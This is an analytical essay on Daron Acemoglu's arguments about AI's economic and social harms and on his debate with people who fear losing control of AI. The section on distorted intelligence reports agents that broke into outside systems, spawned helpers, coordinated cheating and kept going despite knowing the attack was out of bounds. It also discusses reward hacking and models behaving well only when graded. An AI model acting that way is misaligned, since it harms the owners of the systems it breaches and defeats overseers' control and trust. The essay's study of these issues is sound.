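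The economist Joshua Gans bases his critique of the paper on this kind of uncertainty. He also finds a paradox in the definition. Expertise commands a high price because it is scarce, so a tool that gives it to more people tends to lower that price. He points out that schools do the same thing. Reading stopped being a route to high pay once everyone learned to do it, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers.

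His objection reveals a difference between the joint paper and Autor's earlier *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), which welcomed AI as a chance to extend expertise to more workers. The joint paper classes such technology as "ambiguous", because a nurse who can do some of a doctor's work gains while the doctor may lose. It still recommends looser licensing rules so that nurses can do more, so "ambiguous" doesn't mean undesirable. The paradox also weakens when demand grows along with supply, as it did for data scientists.

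Gans also complains that the paper never identifies what the market gets wrong, in the way that the price of fossil fuels leaves out the cost of pollution. He calls its nine proposals a "laundry list of unobjectionable policies". None of the three economists appears to have answered him directly, but the paper contains part of an answer. A tax code that favors software over people and the incentive to replace well-paid workers merely to capture their pay are both specific distortions with specific remedies. Gans's objection is stronger against proposals such as more AI expertise in government, which might be useful but doesn't correct any particular bias. Jacobin, which otherwise defends Acemoglu, also finds his proposals too vague.

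The most concrete proposal concerns health care and education, because governments pay for much of both. Public insurance covered 43 percent of US health spending in 2023, and public money covers 92 percent of school spending. The federal government has used this power before, in a 2009 law that offered hospitals incentives and penalties to adopt electronic records. The share of hospitals with electronic records then rose from about 10 percent to nearly all within a decade. The paper suggests that Medicare and Medicaid could likewise pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools.

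Its other proposals include research grants, competitive prizes, equal taxation of labor and equipment, antitrust enforcement, a say for workers in how companies introduce AI, and legal protection for people whose expertise companies use to train models. In his own essay, Acemoglu also proposes a tax on digital advertising and a market where experts can sell high-quality data.

Such policies have a downside if they discourage automation that would have been very productive. The economists expect driverless taxis to be safer and more convenient than today's taxis, and perhaps cheaper, even though they could put drivers out of work. A city can't decide whether to allow a technology just by asking whether it is pro-worker. Acemoglu thinks pro-worker AI would probably raise productivity more than full automation would, but nobody has compared the two across an economy. The joint paper cites research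 in which some combinations of people and AI did worse than either alone.

In Acemoglu's model, the case against automation is clearest when productivity gains are small, as his estimate implies they will be. If agents prove far more productive than he expects, less of their work will count as "so-so", and the case for holding automation back will be weaker. Labor's share would still fall, but governments could tax the winners instead of steering the technology.

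### Concentrated power

When Acemoglu first set out AI's wider dangers in 2021, he presented them as theory. The published version of *Harms of AI* still says there is "no conclusive evidence suggesting that these costs are imminent or substantial." He thought people should study them anyway, because they might be impossible to reverse later. Evidence on jobs has remained mixed. A study he cited, which he wrote with Autor and others, found that workplaces that adopted AI hired less, whereas the 2026 research on adopters mentioned earlier found that they tend to hire.

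His account of concentrated power begins with personal data. Suppose two sisters want to keep their DNA private. If one sells hers to a testing company, the company also learns a lot about the other. The other sister then has less privacy to protect, so she will accept a lower price for her own data. If each expects the other to sell, the company can buy both sets of data for almost nothing, however much the sisters value their privacy.

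A company with far more data than its competitors can work out what each customer is willing to pay and charge accordingly. It may also stop competing for customers it knows little about, which lets other firms raise their prices too. It can also learn people's weaknesses. Acemoglu mentions that the retailer Target predicted which customers were pregnant and sent them disguised advertisements for baby products.

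*Power and Progress* is about a less visible form of power, the ability to persuade. Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, considers this by far the book's most interesting contribution. If engineers, investors and officials share a few executives' belief in AGI, those executives can set the direction of research without forcing anyone. Automation can also add to these executives' influence, because workers have less bargaining power once their employer can do without them.

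The joint paper has some evidence that companies now dominate AI research. Industry hired close to 70 percent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. The federal government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which the economists consider enough to make a difference. These figures don't measure whether consumers pay more because companies dominate the research.

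Free, downloadable models, which Cowen raised with Acemoglu on Conversations with Tyler, are a reason to worry less because they make it harder for one company to control who can use AI. They do less to offset the advantages of a company that already has a billion users and their data.

Acemoglu's remedies are not entirely consistent. The joint paper recommends antitrust enforcement to give other business models a chance, while *Harms of AI* warns that competition can make some of the harms worse. More AI developers might well mean more variety, but workers gain nothing from it if those developers all compete to sell employers the cheapest replacement for a worker.

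### Misinformation

Acemoglu's theory of misinformation concerns social media, where AI chooses what people see. A right-wing user is likely to suspect a doubtful left-wing story and may call it out. She is less suspicious of a doubtful right-wing story, and more willing to share it if most of her contacts are also on the right, because they are unlikely to embarrass her by pointing out that it is false.

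In this model, a platform that earns money from attention makes more when stories spread. When most stories are reliable, it does well by showing them to both sides. When many are unreliable, the other side would expose them and stop them from spreading, so the platform earns more by keeping the two sides apart, even though that is when echo chambers do the most damage.

Good evidence supports parts of this theory. *Harms of AI* cites a 2018 study which found that false stories on social media spread farther and faster than true ones, and later work showing that algorithms steer people toward news they already agree with. But the effect on people's opinions is much less certain. During the 2020 US election, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the like-minded content shown to some 23,000 Facebook users by about a third. The users' political attitudes did not measurably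 change. A three-month experiment can't rule out an effect that builds up over years, but it counts against the idea that echo chambers polarize people quickly.

Generative AI could make the problem worse because it can produce convincing text and images at almost no cost. Acemoglu's model predicts that platforms will have more to gain from echo chambers if generative AI floods social media with unreliable stories. The model applies less to chatbots, which answer people in private and don't depend on anyone sharing the answer.

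### Surveillance

An employer who can't see whether people are working has a reason to pay them well, because workers don't want to lose a well-paid job. A camera can also keep them working, at a lower cost to the employer. Suppose monitoring costs $2 an hour per worker, adds nothing to output and lets the employer cut pay by $3. The employer gains a dollar, the worker loses three, and the economy is $2 an hour worse off. Acemoglu concludes that employers will monitor more than is good for society, and that AI will add to the problem by making monitoring cheaper.

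Employers can already monitor workers cheaply. The joint paper reports hundreds of AI surveillance systems for workplaces. Teleperformance, a large call-center company, has used AI to watch employees in Colombia through cameras in their homes. The software logs them as "idle" if they don't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sends managers a screenshot if it detects an employee eating at their desk or looking at a phone. The paper also cites research linking surveillance to worse self-reported mental health among workers, but it has no comparable measurement of the pay cut that Acemoglu's theory predicts.

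Governments can use the same technology to find and punish dissenters. *Harms of AI* calls this danger "big brother effects", and the evidence for it has become stronger since 2021. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after political unrest, and that these purchases made later protests less likely.

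## Where they agree and disagree with people who fear losing control of AI

For years Acemoglu cited harms like these as a reason to stop worrying about superintelligence. In *The AI we should fear is already here*, Acemoglu (2021) told Washington Post readers to be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now." By September 2026 he was saying that preventing rogue superintelligence was the more urgent challenge. He still disagrees with many people who fear losing control of AI, but on fewer points than he used to.

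### The distraction argument

In the 2021 article, Acemoglu acknowledged that Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell had warned about a superintelligence running amok. He answered that nearly all progress in AI had been on narrow tasks and involved nothing close to true reasoning. He told readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence" and described how narrow AI was already being used, including in American bail decisions and in China's surveillance of the Uyghurs.

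The blogger Scott Alexander replied the same month, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, that the conclusion does not follow, just as the fact that climate change contributes to hurricanes now doesn't prove that it can't cause famines by 2100. He also complained that the article contained no argument against fearing superintelligence. This is a little unfair, because if AI in 2021 could not reason, superintelligence was probably not close. But that argument is only about timing, and it gets weaker as the models improve.

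Alexander doubted the present harms too. Acemoglu had cited his own study, which found reduced hiring at workplaces with AI, but it also found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Acemoglu was asking readers to worry about one poorly documented danger instead of another. He conceded that year, in *Harms of AI*, that the evidence of serious costs was inconclusive.

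Alexander saw no need to choose between addressing near-term harms and long-term risks. Research into how a model reaches its decisions could explain why an algorithm denied someone parole, and could later reveal whether an AGI was hiding its real goals. But he thought superintelligence differed from technologies like electricity, which help people do evil more efficiently, because it would be a new kind of actor with ethics that people only partly control.

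The distraction argument makes more sense as a claim about public attention. In a 2023 interview with the Richmond Fed's magazine, excerpted by the blogger himaginary (2023), Acemoglu said that arguments about alignment and long-term threats "really confuse the debate", and he partly blamed Hollywood. A year later he added that talk of superintelligence helps the industry attract talent and investment. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, goes further, arguing that warnings about existential risk make flawed systems look all-powerful, feed an arms race with China and reduce policy to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. Supporting the distraction argument would take evidence that fear of extinction reduces concern about problems such as workplace cameras. Even with that evidence, the warnings could still be true, whether or not companies profit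 from them.

Acemoglu made a much better argument in an August 2024 Project Syndicate column, which the Oman Observer also published as *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024). He imagines that AGI, here meaning a superintelligence, arrives in 2040, and that no AI acts on its own before then. In 2039, AI would already be extremely powerful but still under human control. If its owner, which he calls Corporation X, wanted to destroy democracy, it could. It could also do so unintentionally, by enriching its shareholders until inequality became too great for democracy to work. Guardrails inside the models wouldn't help, because the company could use its own technology however it liked. Competition from a Corporation Y might only make both companies more ruthless.

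This shows that aligning AI with its owner isn't enough. Successful alignment could even make Corporation X more dangerous, since a would-be tyrant needs an AI that obeys. But the argument shows only that something terrible could happen before 2040, not that people will keep control afterward. It also assumes that AI will not act for itself in the meantime. Acemoglu allowed for this by saying that if AI began acting for itself sooner, that day would count as the arrival date. Two years later, AI agents were doing things their owners had not authorized.

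### Distorted intelligence

In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into some of OpenAI's own. According to Smith (2026), in *Roundup #87*, OpenAI had told the agents to pursue a single goal relentlessly and never give up. They started new agents and left messages for one another to cheat on their task. The research group METR found that the agents knew the attack was out of bounds and sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, but that this very rarely limited what they did. One justification in their reasoning log read, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

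After this and similar breaches at Anthropic, the heads of several frontier labs joined calls to "pace" AI development. They feared that AI would become both very powerful and severely misaligned. Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, offered a different diagnosis, which has four steps:

1. Labs use reinforcement learning to make models score well on measures such as user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark results. These are imperfect stand-ins for good work, so models also learn to cheat, flatter users and give wrong answers with confidence.
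2. Labs do not build one model for law and another for coding. They repeatedly adjust the weights of a single large model, the numbers that determine its behavior, so training for one task can change how it does everything else.
3. Each round of training may "overfit" the model, which means that it gets better at the measure without getting equally better at the work. The model gains a skill, but its general performance may suffer in ways nobody can foresee. Acemoglu calls the result distorted intelligence.
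4. Developers should therefore use simpler metrics that are harder to game, and confine models to clearly defined domains such as legal work.

In *Forvrengt intelligens på KI-fronten* (2026), a Norwegian version of the article published by Agenda Magasin, Acemoglu writes that most people see the Hugging Face agents as a supercar that has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel from an inferior driver. He sees a car with a good engine whose steering and brakes don't work, and he would keep it off the road until they do.

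Acemoglu had complained about metrics before the incident, in *How AI Fails Us*, where he and his co-authors criticized AI research for judging machines by how well they replicate people. The second and third steps are new, and he offers them as a suspicion, since the models are too complex and opaque for anyone to be sure.

### How well the diagnosis holds up

The first step has good support. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing the race. The boat circled a lagoon and kept hitting the same targets, crashing and catching fire, and on average it outscored human players. That was a simple program in a game, but Anthropic gave a similar explanation for its 2026 breaches. As Acemoglu notes, the company blamed "recklessness" and a readiness to do harm in order to finish a task.

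The third step is harder to support. Acemoglu describes distorted intelligence as a "brittle house of cards" that is more likely to collapse as people demand more of it, but a model that works out what its grader rewards and delivers it is not obviously brittle. Varied training might even encourage this, because guessing what the grader rewards helps in both a coding test and a legal exercise, while a trick for passing one coding test is useless in the legal exercise. If models learn to guess this way, they may carry a useful general skill from task to task but apply it to the wrong goal.

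That would give Acemoglu a new reason to favor training models narrowly, but it would weaken the version of his remedy that he considers more realistic. He suggests that companies could build legal or medical applications that use only some of a large model's capabilities. The underlying model would still have had the varied training, and restricting its use afterward would not remove what it had learned.

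If new capabilities made models steadily more distorted, the most capable models might also cheat the most. The breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic can't settle this, because they don't show how often weaker models would cheat in the same situation. A better test would give many models the same tasks and compare how often they cheat.

If some very capable models rarely cheated, that would support Acemoglu's belief that the fault lies in how labs train their models, but not the idea that more capability means more distortion. Even a low rate would be only partly reassuring, because a model that cheated in 1 percent of runs would cheat 10,000 times in a million runs, and a model that has learned to please graders may behave best when it appears that someone is grading it.

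Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, notes that some people see the breaches as a sign of slapdash network security and testing. Better security would have limited the damage, but poor security does not explain why the agents continued after recognizing that the attack was out of bounds.

The car comparison also fits poorly with METR's finding about what the agents knew. The agents understood the limits of their task and ignored them, whereas a car with bad brakes doesn't know the speed limit. The agents' behavior is much closer to what people who fear losing control have been warning about.

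Gans makes a related objection. Acemoglu asks whether the problem is superintelligence or distorted intelligence, and Gans answers that it can be both. He points to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a superintelligent AI is told to make paperclips and causes a disaster by pursuing that badly chosen metric. Gans is right that the two diagnoses are compatible. Acemoglu also doubts whether this way of training can produce superintelligence at all, and if it can't, the worst outcomes are less likely. His account of why models misbehave would be equally useful to someone who thinks such training can produce superintelligence.

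Acemoglu's position on control is more cautious than his headlines. He writes that he sees no "compelling evidence" that people will lose control of AI models, provided that companies train and monitor them better. People who fear losing control mostly wouldn't object to better training and monitoring, but they doubt that companies racing each other will manage either in time. Acemoglu shares some of that doubt, and he responded "finally!" when safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that the race is irresponsible.

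### Confinement and slowing down

Gans compares Acemoglu's remedy, building walls around AI instead of relying on guardrails in training, to the way laboratories handle dangerous pathogens. He thinks it would work but would restrict experimentation too much. People learned what AI was good for by trying it on everything, and he doubts that the public would know about AI at all if governments had insisted on walls from the start. Walls would also leave experimentation to a few approved organizations. He prefers to deal with AI's distortions as they appear, much as people manage one another's. Gans admits he is biased because he has a stake in an AI start-up that strict rules would probably stop.

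Confining a model to one domain might also protect people less than Gans assumes. The labs' agents were working in a narrow domain, cybersecurity testing, when they attacked outside systems. A model restricted to legal work could still invent a precedent to win a case. The restriction would have to cover the model's access to things like the open internet, as well as the subject it works on.

Acemoglu had already made a formal case for caution in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), written with the economist Todd Lensman. They model a new technology that grows faster than the old one but might cause a disaster through misuse. Nobody knows at first whether it is dangerous. If it is, a disaster could come at any time, and some industries that have adopted the technology may then be unable to switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the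 technology is safe.

If the technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, then after ten years without a disaster the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8 percent. Industries where a disaster would do little damage can adopt the technology early, while those where a disaster would be ruinous should wait. The best path is therefore slow adoption at first and faster adoption later.

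In the model, faster growth can be a reason to wait longer before adopting the technology. A year's delay means society loses one year of benefits, but an irreversible disaster does damage in every later year. If that damage grows along with the technology, faster growth increases the harm from a disaster by more than it increases the benefits lost by waiting. Companies bear only part of the damage, so they adopt too early. A single tax on the technology helps, but it generally can't fix the problem by itself because some industries are riskier than others.

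The result depends heavily on how people learn about AI's harms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's basic model, they learn as time passes, whether or not many companies use the technology. Gans, in a study described in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, assumes that learning depends on use. Some harms, such as the replacement of workers, are hard to assess until companies use AI, so slowing adoption also slows learning. Gans adds the condition that society must be able to withdraw the technology or repair the damage later.

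Gans's reasoning works best for some of the near-term harms that Acemoglu puts first, because they can be reversed. A company that replaces its clerks with bad software can hire clerks again, and watching a few companies try is probably the best way to find out what happens. Acemoglu's own model is most persuasive for the kind of catastrophe he has usually played down, such as the escape of a superintelligence, which nobody could undo.

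People who fear losing control of AI have mostly asked for something other than Acemoglu and Lensman's policy, which would slow the spread of new models through the economy but leave labs free to train any model. The open letter of March 2023, quoted in VoxTalks Economics' *How quickly should we adopt AI*, called for a six-month pause in giant AI experiments, which would slow the building of new models. Acemoglu and Lensman's policy makes sense if the danger is misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a lab's own testing.

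The two groups can agree on a more general call for preparation, such as *We Must Act Now*, the July 2026 statement that all three economists signed. Its four organizers included Tom Cunningham of METR and Anton Korinek, an economist on leave at Anthropic (Stanford Digital Economy Lab). Acemoglu welcomed it as a call to "redirect AI so that its risks are minimized" and so that it benefits workers. The signatories ask for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" (quoted by the MIT Stone Center), but the risk they name is large-scale job displacement (Forbes, 2026). Signing the statement does not commit any of the three economists to a view on whether AI could escape human control.

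### Whose objectives, and who decides

Acemoglu now says that preventing rogue AI and achieving "societal alignment", his term for the broader question of whose interests AI serves, both matter. He points out that AI leaders, whose wealth and political influence have multiplied, have different goals from American workers or people in poor countries. Someone who expects humans to lose control of AI altogether can reply that this question comes second, because an AI that obeys nobody is bad for workers and shareholders alike. Acemoglu thinks it can't wait, because AI companies are already choosing AI's objectives.

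Gans agrees with much of this. He writes that someone always chooses what a model is trained to do, and that the people who rate its answers put their own judgment into it. He mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for its models without a public convention. People outside a company may never notice the biases its staff have built into its models.

In the exchange with Gans, Acemoglu argues that if AI is even half as important as its developers say, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He is unconvinced by much of the usual case for leaving it to experts, which is that politics is too polarized, most citizens don't understand AI, competition will keep the labs in line, and today's AI leaders are ethical enough to trust. He says that big decisions sometimes bring divided societies together. The decisions he names in *World must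 carefully consider AI's purpose* include antitrust action, limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and rights for people over their data.

Public oversight has its own dangers. Alexander pointed out in 2021 that the 16th-century Catholic Church would have been eager to oversee the printing press, and that the problem with China's surveillance state is not too little government involvement. Acemoglu's emphasis on democratic control partly answers him. Voters can decide questions such as whether AI should give legal advice, but democratic control doesn't help much with engineering problems such as designing a test that a model can't cheat.

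Acemoglu accepts that the two problems need different responses, so he could leave safety to engineers and let voters decide what AI should be used for. But his proposal to confine AI to particular domains would be hard to divide this way, because a list of permitted uses is a safety rule that also determines which businesses can exist.
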